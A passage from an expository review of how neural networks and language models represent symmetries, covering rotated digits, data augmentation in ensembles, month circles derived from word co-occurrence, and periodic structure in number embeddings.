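Real digits don't alternate so evenly, so Perin and Deny averaged the entries of the similarity table to make it circulant. They acknowledge that nothing justifies this step in advance, but the formula then closely matched the exact kernel error for many pairs of digits and roughly matched the errors of ordinary trained networks. For plain networks, the eigenvalue $\lambda_N$ rises with the distance between the centres of the two orbits, and the average in the denominator rises as the poses within each orbit get closer together. A round 0, for example, hardly changes as it turns, so its poses are very close together.

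A network of this kind classifies the missing pose correctly if that pose looks more like slightly tilted copies of the same digit than like the other digits. In the theory, the complete sets of poses for the other digits serve only as competing examples and don't teach the network that turning a digit leaves its identity unchanged. Resemblance can also give the wrong answer, because an upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4. Accuracy rose gradually as the number of angles grew, both in the theory and in the trained networks, whereas it should have jumped at some point if a network had learned the general rule.

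### Symmetries built into the design

Networks can extend a symmetry perfectly if it is built into their design. A convolutional network whose last step averages over all positions is exactly invariant to shifts, so the formula's error is zero. Perin and Deny confirmed this on digits shifted sideways. When the last layer gave each position its own weights, the network no longer extended the symmetry reliably, even though it still applied the same filters at every position.

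The averaging network also did surprisingly well on rotated digits, with low but nonzero errors, although it wasn't designed to handle rotation. Perin and Deny suspect this is because small patches of an image look similar after rotation. This exception shows that two images can differ greatly pixel by pixel and still be close together for a network with a particular design.

Animals may have some symmetries built in too. Perin and Deny cite a 2013 experiment by Justin Wood in which newborn chicks recognised an unfamiliar virtual object from several viewpoints. Human infants, however, seem to learn to rotate objects mentally some time after birth. If evolution supplied part of what animals know about rotation, a network trained in the same symmetric world could still lack that knowledge.

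### Training on every transformed copy

Engineers often use data augmentation, adding transformed copies of the training examples, such as each photograph at every angle, so that the network doesn't have to discover the symmetry itself. Two theorems show that full augmentation produces exact equivariance, but only for an ensemble, meaning the average prediction of many networks that start from different random weights.

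*Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proved this for infinitely wide networks, at every moment of training and for every possible input, including images unlike any in the training data. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2024) extended the result to networks of finite width. The extension requires that any starting weights be as likely as their transformed version, and that the network's design allow the transformed version of any weights it allows.

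The proof for finite networks transfers a rotation from the inputs to the weights, like the earlier argument about one neuron on the calendar. If a network misclassifies a digit lying on its left side, rotating its weights gives a network that misclassifies the digit lying on its right side instead. Both sets of starting weights are equally likely, and training on symmetric data keeps the two resulting networks equally likely, so these errors even out in the average over networks.

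To test this, Nordenfors and Flinth trained 1,000 small convolutional networks on digits with random quarter-turns. They showed the ensemble each test image in all four orientations and counted how many of the four, including the original, got the same answer as the original. The average was 3.97 for digits and 3.89 for photographs of animals and vehicles, which the networks had never seen. With filters whose shape broke the condition on the design, and ordinary random starting weights, the averages were 3.91 for digits and 3.66 for photographs. The answers to the photographs were consistent but meaningless, because the networks could only answer with digits.

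These theorems don't conflict with the missing-pose experiment, where withholding a pose made the training data asymmetric. They are also weak evidence about what any single network has learned. Gerken and Kessel's result holds even before training, when the average output is zero for every input. So an ensemble can be perfectly invariant even if none of its members encodes the symmetry, and the natural abstraction hypothesis is about what individual learners encode. The evidence for single networks is less favourable. Perin and Deny cite a 2023 paper by Moskalev and colleagues as showing that networks trained on augmented data may fail to be equivariant outside the training distribution.

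### What the data leave open

Even a perfect learner might not be able to infer the symmetry from its data. Portilheiro (2022), in *A tradeoff between universality of equivariant models and learnability of symmetries*, points out that examples of one function can't identify the group behind them, because the function may have other symmetries too. Suppose someone labels each pattern on the four-lamp wheel with the number of lit lamps. The four turns of the wheel leave every label unchanged, but so do all 24 ways of rearranging the lamps.

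More functions help only up to a point, because two groups with the same orbits have the same invariant functions. For example, the twelve shifts of the calendar put all the months in one orbit. Adding the reflection that runs the calendar backwards doesn't change that orbit, so no invariant function of a month can show whether the reflection belongs to the group.

Portilheiro also proved a limit on learning functions and their symmetries together. It applies to families of equivariant networks that meet certain conditions, including that respecting one symmetry group automatically means respecting another. Such a family either can't learn some functions together with their groups, or the functions it can learn don't determine the group. The result doesn't rule out learning symmetries in general, since networks based on a generalised form of convolution avoid this ambiguity under natural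 conditions.

The digit experiment leaves a similar choice open. Its training labels fit the rule "rotation never changes a digit", but they also fit the narrower rule "rotation never changes these nine digits", so fitting them well doesn't favour the broader rule. The narrower rule is plausible, because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. Portilheiro notes, in discussing earlier work, that imposing a symmetry restricts the functions a model can use, so a model that only minimises its loss can be expected to impose none. A bias towards the broader rule has to come from the learner's design or training, and learners in the same environment may differ in both.

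### Features, paired images and more data

The theory assumes infinite width, so it may not apply to real networks, whose kernels change during training as they learn features. Perin and Deny found that their finite networks still behaved much as the theory predicts, but they tested only small networks trained on simple images. They accept that other starting weights, designs or data might allow a network to learn the symmetry.

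The group-multiplication experiments support this objection. In them, finite networks learned waves or coset patterns and eventually gave the right answers for pairs they had never seen. Some networks can therefore extend a group's structure to new cases, and a theory in which features never change can't describe how they learn to do so. But these results don't show that networks do the same with images, where they could fit most of the data more easily by relying on the resemblance between nearby poses.

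Training without labels may also help. Perin and Deny report that networks trained with self-supervised methods, which pair an image with a transformed copy, can partly extend transformations, including 3D rotations, to classes of objects absent from training. This is better evidence that a network has learned the symmetry than success on familiar objects would be. But in many of these methods people choose the transformations, so the network doesn't have to discover which changes matter. Views of an object as it turns could provide similar pairs without that choice.

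Large models are also trained on far more data than the networks in the digit experiment. The theory predicts that this helps, because more examples fill the gaps between poses. Improvement with more data is therefore not evidence that a network has learned the symmetry. Filling the gaps also takes many more examples when several transformations combine. For example, eight angles, eight sizes and eight lighting directions give 512 versions of each object.

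### Objects in unusual poses

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested larger networks on computer-generated images of 51 everyday objects, such as a canoe and a corkscrew. The viewer saw an object upright or rotated, without a background, and chose its name from two options, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Viewer | Upright (% correct) | Rotated (% correct) |
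| --- | --- | --- |
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100 | 79.7 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

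The choice of images somewhat exaggerates the networks' weakness. Ollikka and colleagues selected the rotated images using another network, EfficientNet, which had misidentified 45 of the 96. On the rotated images that EfficientNet got right, the best of the five vision networks scored 82 per cent, while people were almost perfect. The best network had trained on 3.6 billion images, so a very large data set was not enough to close the gap.

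The two Gemini models nearly matched people, which shows that some trained networks can handle unusual poses, but not how they do it. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the models may have trained on more images or more rotated objects, or may have seen the test objects, which were available online. Ruling out these explanations would require knowing which objects the training data showed in which poses, as Perin and Deny did. The models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't describe current systems.

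Ollikka and colleagues report earlier work in which networks trained on images rotated in the plane coped well with such rotations but still struggled when objects turned in depth. Networks can also agree with one another about an object while disagreeing with people. The five vision networks made mistakes that were more consistent with each other than with those of people who saw each image for 40 milliseconds. For example, the networks took a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks, while most people recognized it by its overall shape.

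### Recognising an object and naming its angle

A model should recognise a chair at any angle, but it must keep track of the angle to say how far the chair is tilted. More recent tests of multimodal models, which process both images and text, have focused on judging the angle. Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*, asked models whether each of 350 images was upright or rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Most models reliably identified upright images, and some identified upside-down ones, but none could reliably tell 90 degrees from 270. Further training on the task greatly improved performance at 180 degrees but did not solve the problem of telling 90 from 270. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2026) describes a broader test of how 24 multimodal models judge the orientation of objects. Most did poorly, especially on detailed questions, and closed models did better but still poorly overall.

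These failures can occur even when a model encodes the angle. A multimodal model usually has a visual encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a language model, which uses that list to answer questions. In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026), four such systems all failed when asked how far an image or object had been rotated, yet a linear regression on the encoder's output could predict the rotation to within 3 degrees. The encoders had kept the angle, which an invariant representation would discard, but the complete systems did not use it to answer correctly.

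## Language statistics: why the months form a circle

In the digit experiments, researchers put the symmetry into the data by rotating every image. Language models place the months on a circle, in calendar order, even though nobody arranged their training text around the calendar. They place historical years along a curve. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found a rough map of the world in Llama-2 models. A linear probe (a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers) could predict a place's latitude and longitude from the models' activity on its name. Researchers call such curves and surfaces representation manifolds.

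Karkada and colleagues trace all three patterns to translation symmetry in text, which means that shifting two items by the same amount doesn't change how often they appear together. This roughly holds for years and places as well as months.

### From word counts to coordinates

The derivation starts with word embedding models, which are much simpler than large language models. Such a model gives each word one fixed list of numbers, its embedding, and learns only from how often pairs of words appear close together. Karkada and colleagues counted pairs up to 16 words apart in about 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of the pair $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ the probability of word $i$. The co-occurrence matrix

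$$
M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(P_{ij} + P_i P_j\right)}
$$

compares each pair with chance. The entry is 0 if two words meet as often as they would in shuffled text, and 2/3 if they meet twice as often.

Training a standard model such as word2vec roughly amounts to adjusting the embeddings until the dot product of any two (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) is close to their entry in $M$. The embeddings can't match every entry, because there are 25,000 words and far fewer dimensions. Training instead approximates the best fit, whose coordinates come from the eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues. This is the same method that placed January, April, July and October on a circle earlier.

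In Wikipedia, the twelve-by-twelve block of $M$ for the months is close to circulant, so its eigenvectors are close to the calendar's waves. But training finds the eigenvectors of the whole matrix, not the block, so this doesn't yet show that the months' embeddings follow those waves. Karkada and colleagues complete the argument by assuming that the embeddings have enough dimensions to reproduce $M$ exactly. The dot products between months then equal the entries of the block, which determ
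ine where the months lie relative to one another. The principal components of the months, the directions in which they spread out most, must therefore be sine and cosine waves of the calendar.

The simplest version of the proof also assumes that $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, but the real matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. A more general version allows for them, but it is harder to apply, so the published comparisons mostly use the simple version. The simple version predicts the frequencies of the waves and their relative sizes well, but usually not their absolute size.

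### The circle and its ripples

How large each wave is depends on how association fades with time. In Wikipedia it falls roughly exponentially, once one allows for the fact that January comes both before and after April. If half a year counts as one unit of time, the wave with $n$ cycles a year has the squared amplitude

$$
a_n^2 = \frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 \pi^2 n^2},
$$

where $\sigma$ is the time over which association falls by a factor of about 2.7. The formula is a limit for a cycle divided among infinitely many words, but Karkada and colleagues also give a version for a finite number. With $\sigma = 1$, the two versions give similar results:

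| Cycles a year | $a_n^2$, infinitely many words | $a_n^2$, twelve months | Share of the months' total variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 9% |

A flat plot of the two largest components therefore shows a circle. A third dimension adds a wave that rises and falls twice a year, to a height of about half the circle's radius. This bends the circle into the rim of a saddle. Further dimensions add smaller, faster ripples.

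The circle stands out because the association between dates fades slowly as they get further apart. The largest squared amplitude can be at most four times the next largest, and with $\sigma = 0.1$, or about 18 days, the ratio would be only 1.3. Text in which each date was associated only with nearby days would be just as symmetric, but its circle would hardly stand out from the ripples.

In Bach's music, a different wave dominates. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the theory from cycles to any finite group and to continuous groups such as the rotations of a sphere, with irreps in place of waves. The paper first repeated the month result on a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. Replacing the entry for each pair of months with the average for its interval still explained 87 per cent of the variation among the entries.

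They then counted which chords occur close together in 371 of Bach's chorales. There are twelve major and twelve minor triads, which are chords of three notes. Transposition moves every note up or down by the same amount, and inversion turns a chord upside down, which exchanges major and minor. Together they generate a group of 24 operations, whose combined effect can depend on the order in which they are applied. Averaging over pairs of chords that the group maps to each other explained 82 per cent of the variation, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much. Transposition alone explained 83 per cent but needs 26 free numbers instead of 19, so including inversion simplifies the description with almost no loss of accuracy.

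The strongest irrep for the chords corresponds to five cycles, not one. In tonal music, chords a fifth (seven semitones) apart often go together. In the earlier formula for $\lambda_k$, a large strength at a distance of seven places (five the other way round) favours $k = 5$. The plot therefore puts C major between F and G, as in the circle of fifths. Months and chords share a twelvefold symmetry, but that alone is not enough to predict which circle each will form.

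### Years have two ends

Unlike the months, the years from 1700 to 2020 don't form a cycle. A year at either end of the range has neighbours on only one side, so the block for the years isn't circulant, even if association depends only on the gap between two years. Karkada and colleagues solved the case where association fades exponentially with that gap. The components are still sine and cosine waves, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles.

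If the unit of time is half the period and $\sigma = 1$ again, the largest component completes about 0.65 of a cycle over the period, so it mostly separates early years from late ones. The next completes about 1.05 cycles and separates the middle of the period from both ends. Plotting the two against each other gives a horseshoe. Unlike the months' sine and cosine, they have different eigenvalues (0.39 and 0.17 in the units of the table above), so the data determine the individual axes as well as the plane.

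The predicted curves closely fit the Wikipedia embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020, apart from kinks around the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those wars that their years have unusual co-occurrence statistics, which breaks the symmetry slightly.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found a larger departure. They measured distances along the curve for the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Recent years lay further apart than early ones. Replacing each year with the logarithm of how many years it came before 2019 fitted the distances much better, with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, 1939 is as far from 1979 as 1979 is from 1999.

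Calling the logarithm the true coordinate would restore translation symmetry but weaken the claim, because stretching a timeline after seeing the data can make many uneven patterns look even. The calendar is better evidence because we know the distances between its dates in advance. Modell and colleagues found that, in a text embedding model from OpenAI, distance along the loop formed by the 365 days of the year rose in proportion to calendar time, with a correlation of 0.97.

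They explain the geometry differently. They assume that the similarity of two nearby representations depends only on the distance between the things represented, and prove that lengths along the manifold then match lengths in the concept, up to a choice of unit. The proof works for any concept with a notion of distance, with or without a symmetry, but it doesn't explain why similarity should depend on distance. Karkada and colleagues explain this by starting from word counts.

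### Maps, probes and larger models

Places have two coordinates and don't lie on a regular grid, so there is no exact formula for their components. For the 48 contiguous states of the USA, Karkada and colleagues assumed that association falls exponentially with the distance between two states' centres, and computed the eigenvectors numerically. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues vary slowly across the country. Similar patterns appeared in Wikipedia embeddings, in the text embedding model EmbeddingGemma and in the language model Gemma 2 2B. Karkada and colleagues compared the patterns qualitatively and chose the two parameters of their exponential model by eye, though other choices gave much the same patterns.

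They also set aside Gemma's largest component for the states, because it separated names such as West Virginia, which the model splits into two tokens (pieces of text), from names that are a single token. Gemma processes years digit by digit, and so represents 1735, 1835 and 1935 as similar. Neither pattern reflects geography or time. The predicted shapes are clearly present in the large model, but its representations also contain other structure, so an analyst has to decide what to leave out.

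The theory also explains how a linear probe can read a year off a curve. The probe approximates a straight line by adding waves together, and its error is the part of the line that the available waves can't reproduce. For many evenly spaced points on a cycle cut open at one place, one sine and cosine pair leaves 39 per cent of the variance unexplained, five pairs leave 11 per cent and ten leave 6 per cent. In general, the squared error of a probe that uses the $r$ largest components falls in proportion to $1/r$. For a map it falls only as $1/\sqrt{r}$, because the waves have to cover two directions.

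Karkada and colleagues proved this for cyclic scales but tested it on embeddings of the years 1900 to 2020, where the error on the training years fell at about the predicted rate. A probe can therefore succeed without the network having a separate "year" direction, because a few slow waves are enough. These waves appear whenever association fades smoothly with distance.

### Erasing the link between months

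To test whether the months' circle depends only on how often months appear together, Karkada and colleagues set every entry of $M$ between two months to zero, as if months appeared together only as often as chance predicts. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for the 25,000 words. The months (leaving out May) still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their embeddings were close to the erased entries.

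The information came from other words. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" the other way round. In their model of this effect, every seasonal word $i$ has its own time of year $t_i$, and its probability at time $t$ is

$$
P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\bigl(1 + g(t - t_i)\bigr),
$$

where $g$ is largest at zero and falls off on both sides. If words occur independently once the time of year is known, the association of any two depends only on the gap between their times. The translation symmetry is then a consequence of a hidden variable that many words share, and one no longer has to assume it separately.

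The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while the erased block always has the same 144 entries, so erasing it distorts the circle less when there are more seasonal words. For example, suppose the seasonal words are spread evenly over the year, and the association of two words is proportional to the cosine of the angle between their dates. With 108 other seasonal words, erasing the months' block and keeping the two largest dimensions shrinks the months' circle by 9 per cent. With only ten, the circle shrinks by 36 per cent but keeps its shape, and with none it disappears.

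The result is similar for real text. Karkada and colleagues rebuilt the embeddings from just the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the months' block erased, and recovered the order of the months. Using the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words did not recover the order, because number words have no season. The error fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of seasonal words. Adding words chosen at random from the vocabulary helped less.

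In the simple version of the theory, embeddings with as many dimensions as words would reproduce the zeros too. Embeddings with fewer dimensions have to use them for patterns shared by many words, such as the seasons.

This makes the season resemble the natural latents of Wentworth and Lorell. The assumption that words are independent given the time of year is their mediation condition. The ablation supports something like redundancy, since one can erase the months' direct links and still recover the calendar from the rest of the vocabulary. But this redundancy exists only across a whole body of text. A single page that mentions skiing hints at the month but doesn't determine it, so the season falls well short of a natural latent for individual texts.

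### A network with room to spare

In separate experiments, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, 2026) found that symmetric data didn't always produce a circle. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia. The learned directions for the months formed a circle when the network compressed each input to 1,000 numbers.

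Compression makes the overlap between words useful. If "December" and "Christmas" share part of their directions, then seeing one helps the network reconstruct the other. As Prieto and colleagues gave the network more dimensions, the months' directions moved closer to right angles with each other and the circle faded, though the Roman numerals kept their order for longer. In a simpler test with twelve artificial features on a cycle, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions it put them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve it gave each feature its own direction.

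Training on symmetric data is therefore not enough to produce the circle. Word2vec keeps the circle because its training objective is to match the co-occurrence matrix. An autoencoder only has to reproduce its input, and it uses correlations when it has too few dimensions. Prieto and colleagues also found that weight decay brought back clusters of related words in a network with more dimensions. Language models have far more words and facts to store than dimensions, and engineers usually train them with weight decay, so the circle is not surprising there. But the geometry that these models share is then partly a result of their similar size limits and training methods.

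Circles and maps can also arise without any correlations in the data, as the circles for modular addition did. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one US city to another, showing it each pair at most once. The task required coordinates, so the network learned a map of the cities, and a probe trained on some of them could locate the others. One can't tell from the shape alone whether correlations or the task produced it, but one can check whether words that lie close together in the representation also occur together in the training data.

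### Context and other concepts

The proofs cover only embeddings that give each word the same position in every sentence, so they don't explain how a model handles a word with two meanings, such as "May". Because "May" is both a month and a verb, Karkada and colleagues excluded it when they computed the axes for most of their plots of Wikipedia embeddings. A language model given only the word "May" also places it away from the circle in every layer. In the prompt "The month of the year is May", this distortion fades from layer to layer. No existing theory derives from word counts how the model uses context to select the right meaning.

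The theory also predicts positions only for words that exist, so it doesn't imply that a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday has any meaning in a network. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) concludes that the weekdays in language models behave more like seven separate states than like points on a continuous ring.

Many concepts don't vary along a continuous scale. Karkada and colleagues' theory covers continuous attributes, and related work covers two-valued ones such as male and female. Nested categories, such as terriers within dogs and dogs within mammals, also have a characteristic geometry in language models, but this theory doesn't explain it. Storan and colleagues' theory allows any symmetry group, but they still expect many families of words to have no such symmetry, and they chose months, chords and stars because these do. The successes don't show how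 much of a language model's knowledge has this form.

### Symmetry in text and symmetry in the world

These proofs use a symmetry of text. The calendar is a cycle, and English-language text reflects it well, but text also reflects who wrote it. In Australia, August is a better month for skiing than December. A model trained only on Australian text might form the same circle of months but with the positions of "ski" and "beach" swapped.

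World maps are a harder case, because text might not encode distances across national borders at all. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's test on nearly 40,000 places with ordinary word embeddings, averaging the embeddings of the words in each place's name. These averages explained about half of the variance in latitude and longitude, compared with 88 per cent for Llama-2-7B. Embeddings trained for whole Wikipedia entries, which gave each place its own embedding, explained 79 per cent.

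Guessing the average position of places in the correct country explains 96 per cent of the variance, so these scores are weaker evidence for a map than they seem. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and below 0.1 for the averaged word embeddings. Barenholtz also left out each of five continents in turn, trained probes on all the other places, and tested them on the missing continent. For every representation, the predictions were worse than guessing that continent's average position. Places in one country share a language, institutions and a currency, so they share vocabulary whether they are 50 or 500 kilometres apart. This sorting by country could explain most of the world map's success, even if association didn't fade smoothly with distance. The map of the US states is better evidence for translation symmetry, since all its places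 are in one country.

The night sky is a spherical test case for the idea. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven open models prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is" for 188 stars, constellations and other objects. In six of the models, a linear fit to the largest components of the activity predicted the sky positions of objects it had not been fitted on, with a median error as low as 12 to 21 degrees, depending on the model. With prompts about an object's age or mythology, the sphere almost vanished from the largest components. Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked whether co-occurrence in the training text could explain the sphere.

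Storan and colleagues answer that it can. If association depends only on the angle between two objects, the components should be spherical harmonics, which are to a sphere what sine and cosine waves are to a circle. They found the predicted sequence in five of the seven models, including patterns finer than those that form the sphere itself. General text did not explain where this came from. In the 17-million-word Wikipedia sample, association between the objects had almost no relation to their positions in the sky, since names like Cancer usually refer to something else. The relation did appear in four old guides to stargazing, and embeddings from these books put 39 objects roughly in their true places.

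That evidence is weaker than the evidence for the months. Storan and colleagues started with 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which association tracked true position, so their selection ensured some agreement with the sky. Their simulations suggest that a collection 32 to 64 times as large would give a sphere as sharp as the one in Mistral Large 2, one of the seven models, and a large model could well have been trained on that much text. Nobody has checked this by counting the words in such a model's training data. If the explanation is right, the sphere depends on a small, specialised part of the training data, which the wording of the prompt makes more influential.

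## Shared geometry without shared use

Word counts can lead many language models to arrange the months in the same circle, but models with the same pattern may not have learned the same thing. The pattern may carry too little information to be useful, or a model may not use it to compute an answer. Numbers are a good test of the first possibility, because it is easy to check whether a model's representation of 37 encodes that 37 is odd or ends in 7.

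### The same peaks everywhere

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the embeddings that language models give to whole numbers, typically 0 to 999. They put the embeddings in numerical order and split them into waves of different periods. A peak at period 10 means that part of the embedding repeats every ten numbers, so 7, 17 and 27 are similar in that part.

Every model examined had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The models included transformers such as GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, newer designs such as Mamba, and older word embeddings such as GloVe. But the same peaks appear without any model, in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

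For a stricter test, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a number's remainder from its embedding. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect score. With ten possible remainders, a kappa of 85 means the probe is right 86.5 per cent of the time. They call the shared peaks spectral convergence, and they call it geometric convergence when a linear probe can also separate the remainders by their embeddings.

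They then trained a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet and an LSTM on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. The last two are recurrent networks, which read text in order and update a memory as they go. Gated DeltaNet is a recent design, and the LSTM dates from 1997.

| Source of the numbers' representation | Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 | Kappa, remainder after dividing by 2 | Kappa, remainder after dividing by 10 |
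| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | Yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | Yes | Chance | Chance |
| Frequencies in the text | Yes | Chance | Chance |

The LSTM's peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. The LSTM had 232 million parameters and the other two models about 320 million, but size is unlikely to be the main reason for the LSTM's lower scores. They rose to 85 and 39 when Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged.

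### Why a peak is not enough

A simple construction shows how a peak can coexist with a useless embedding. Write each number as $n = r + mT$, where $r$ is its remainder after dividing by $T$ and $m$ counts the complete blocks of $T$ below it. Then place the number on a line at

$$
e(n) = Ar + Bm.
$$

Increasing $A$ moves different remainders apart, and increasing $B$ moves different blocks apart. With $T = 2$ and $A = 1$, the first eight numbers land here:

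| $n$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position if $B = 0.1$ | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Position if $B = 1.5$ | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

In the first row of positions, a cut at 0.65 separates the even numbers from the odd ones. In the second row, even and odd numbers alternate, and no single cut classifies more than five of the eight correctly. With a thousand numbers, the best cut would classify only 50.1 per cent of them correctly.

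The wave is equally strong in both rows. Let $\Phi_T$ be the total power at period $T$ and its overtones, $N$ the number of embeddings, and $S_B$ the average squared distance from each remainder's average position to the overall average. Then $\Phi_T = N S_B$. In both rows the odd numbers lie on average 1 further along than the even ones, so $S_B = 0.25$ and $\Phi_2 = 2$. The power depends only on the averages, but a probe's accuracy also depends on the spread around each average. In the LSTM, that spread was much larger than the differences between remainders.

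Fu and colleagues proved that this can happen for any period, with an arbitrarily strong peak and a linear classifier arbitrarily close to chance. They also state that no linear probe can beat chance without power at period $T$. This is slightly too strong, because their proof shows only that the numbers with each remainder have the same average position. Suppose four even numbers lie at 0, 0, 0 and 4, and four odd numbers all lie at 1. Both groups average 1, but a cut at 0.5 classifies seven of the eight correctly. The claim does hold for logistic regression, the kind of linear probe they used, because it achieves its lowest loss by ignoring the embedding when the classes have equal sizes and equal averages.

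### What the probes pick up

To find out where the usable structure comes from, Fu and colleagues retrained the transformer with various kinds of information removed:

| Change to the training | Kappa, remainder after dividing by 10 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2 |
| Text cut into pieces of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers can interact | 53.0 |
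| No two numbers can interact | 45.0 |
| Text cut into pieces of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers exchanged for runs of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random one, with overall frequencies kept | Chance |

All these models had nearly the same peaks, even the last one, whose training text contained no information about numbers except how common each one is. The scores fell gradually, so the transformer must combine several sources, including the words around a number and the other numbers nearby. Word2vec, trained on the same text, scored only 29.3. Counts of nearby words, which explain the circle of months well, therefore account for only part of what the transformer learned about numbers.

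The optimizer, the rule that uses errors to update the weights, also affected the scores. Switching from Muon to the more common AdamW lowered the transformer's score from 85.4 to 72.1 but raised the score of another design, Mamba-2, from 76.7 to 80.1. The peaks hardly changed in either case.

Geometric convergence may also help a model learn arithmetic. When Fu and colleagues trained two of their transformers further on addition, the one first trained on ordinary text learned faster than the one first trained on random numbers. But a model also learns much else about numbers from ordinary text, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the remainders.

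### A symmetry of notation

In base ten, adding ten to a number leaves its last digit unchanged. This symmetry comes from the notation, and a different notation would have a different one. Fu and colleagues tested the effect of notation by training models from scratch on addition in three bases. With base ten, probes could recover the remainders after dividing by 2, 5 and 10. With base fifteen, they could recover the remainders for 3, 5 and 15. With base sixteen, the models had peaks at arbitrary periods and the probes did no better than chance.

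Their explanation is that addition in base ten splits into two independent problems, one for remainders after dividing by 2 and one for remainders after dividing by 5, just as the calendar splits into 3 and 4. Base fifteen splits in the same way, but base sixteen doesn't, because 16 is not the product of two smaller numbers with no common factor. This explanation fits the results, though three bases are too few to establish it.

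How numbers are divided into tokens also affects whether a model represents remainders. In nine-digit addition with three-digit tokens, each token in the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, apart from carrying. In models trained on this task, probes separated the remainders for 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly with either optimizer. When every number fitted into a single token, the model had no separate digits to work with, and the probes stayed near chance. Even whether such a model learned to add new pairs could depend on the random seed.

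This matters for the natural abstraction hypothesis because models can share a feature that comes from a human convention rather than from the structure of the environment. Whether a heap of stones is even or odd doesn't depend on notation, but nothing about heaps of stones makes groups of ten special. Language models share features with period 10 because they all learn from people who write in base ten. Training on more text from the same culture can't reveal that these features depend on a convention, since all of the text follows it.

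At least one large model encodes more than a number's last digit. Fu and colleagues probed eight published models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters, and all had nearly perfect scores for remainders after dividing by 2, 5 and 10. For remainders after dividing by 7, which the last digit doesn't reveal, seven of the models scored below 6. The largest, DeepSeek-V3, scored 84.

### Changing the day inside a network

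A probe can read information that the network itself never uses. To test for use, researchers change the network's activity and see whether its answer changes. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, did this with the circles of days and months. They asked models to continue sentences such as "Two days from Monday is":

| Model | Days right, out of 49 | Months right, out of 144 |
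| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 also has clear circles of days and months, but it does no better than guessing on the calculation, so having the circles is not enough to do it.

Engels and colleagues located the circle in the activity at the word "Monday" in the two models that could do the task, and moved the point to another day's position. They set the rest of the activity at that word to its average over all the prompts, so that it no longer indicated the day. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activity with that of the other day. They also tried points inside and outside Mistral's circle, and found that the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

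This experiment shows that the later layers can work out the answer when the circle is their only information about the day. Because the researchers averaged out everything else, it doesn't show how much the model relies on the circle when other information is available. It also doesn't show how the model adds two days to Monday. The model could rotate the point by two-sevenths of a turn, or use the circle only to identify the starting day.

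### Adding months in base ten

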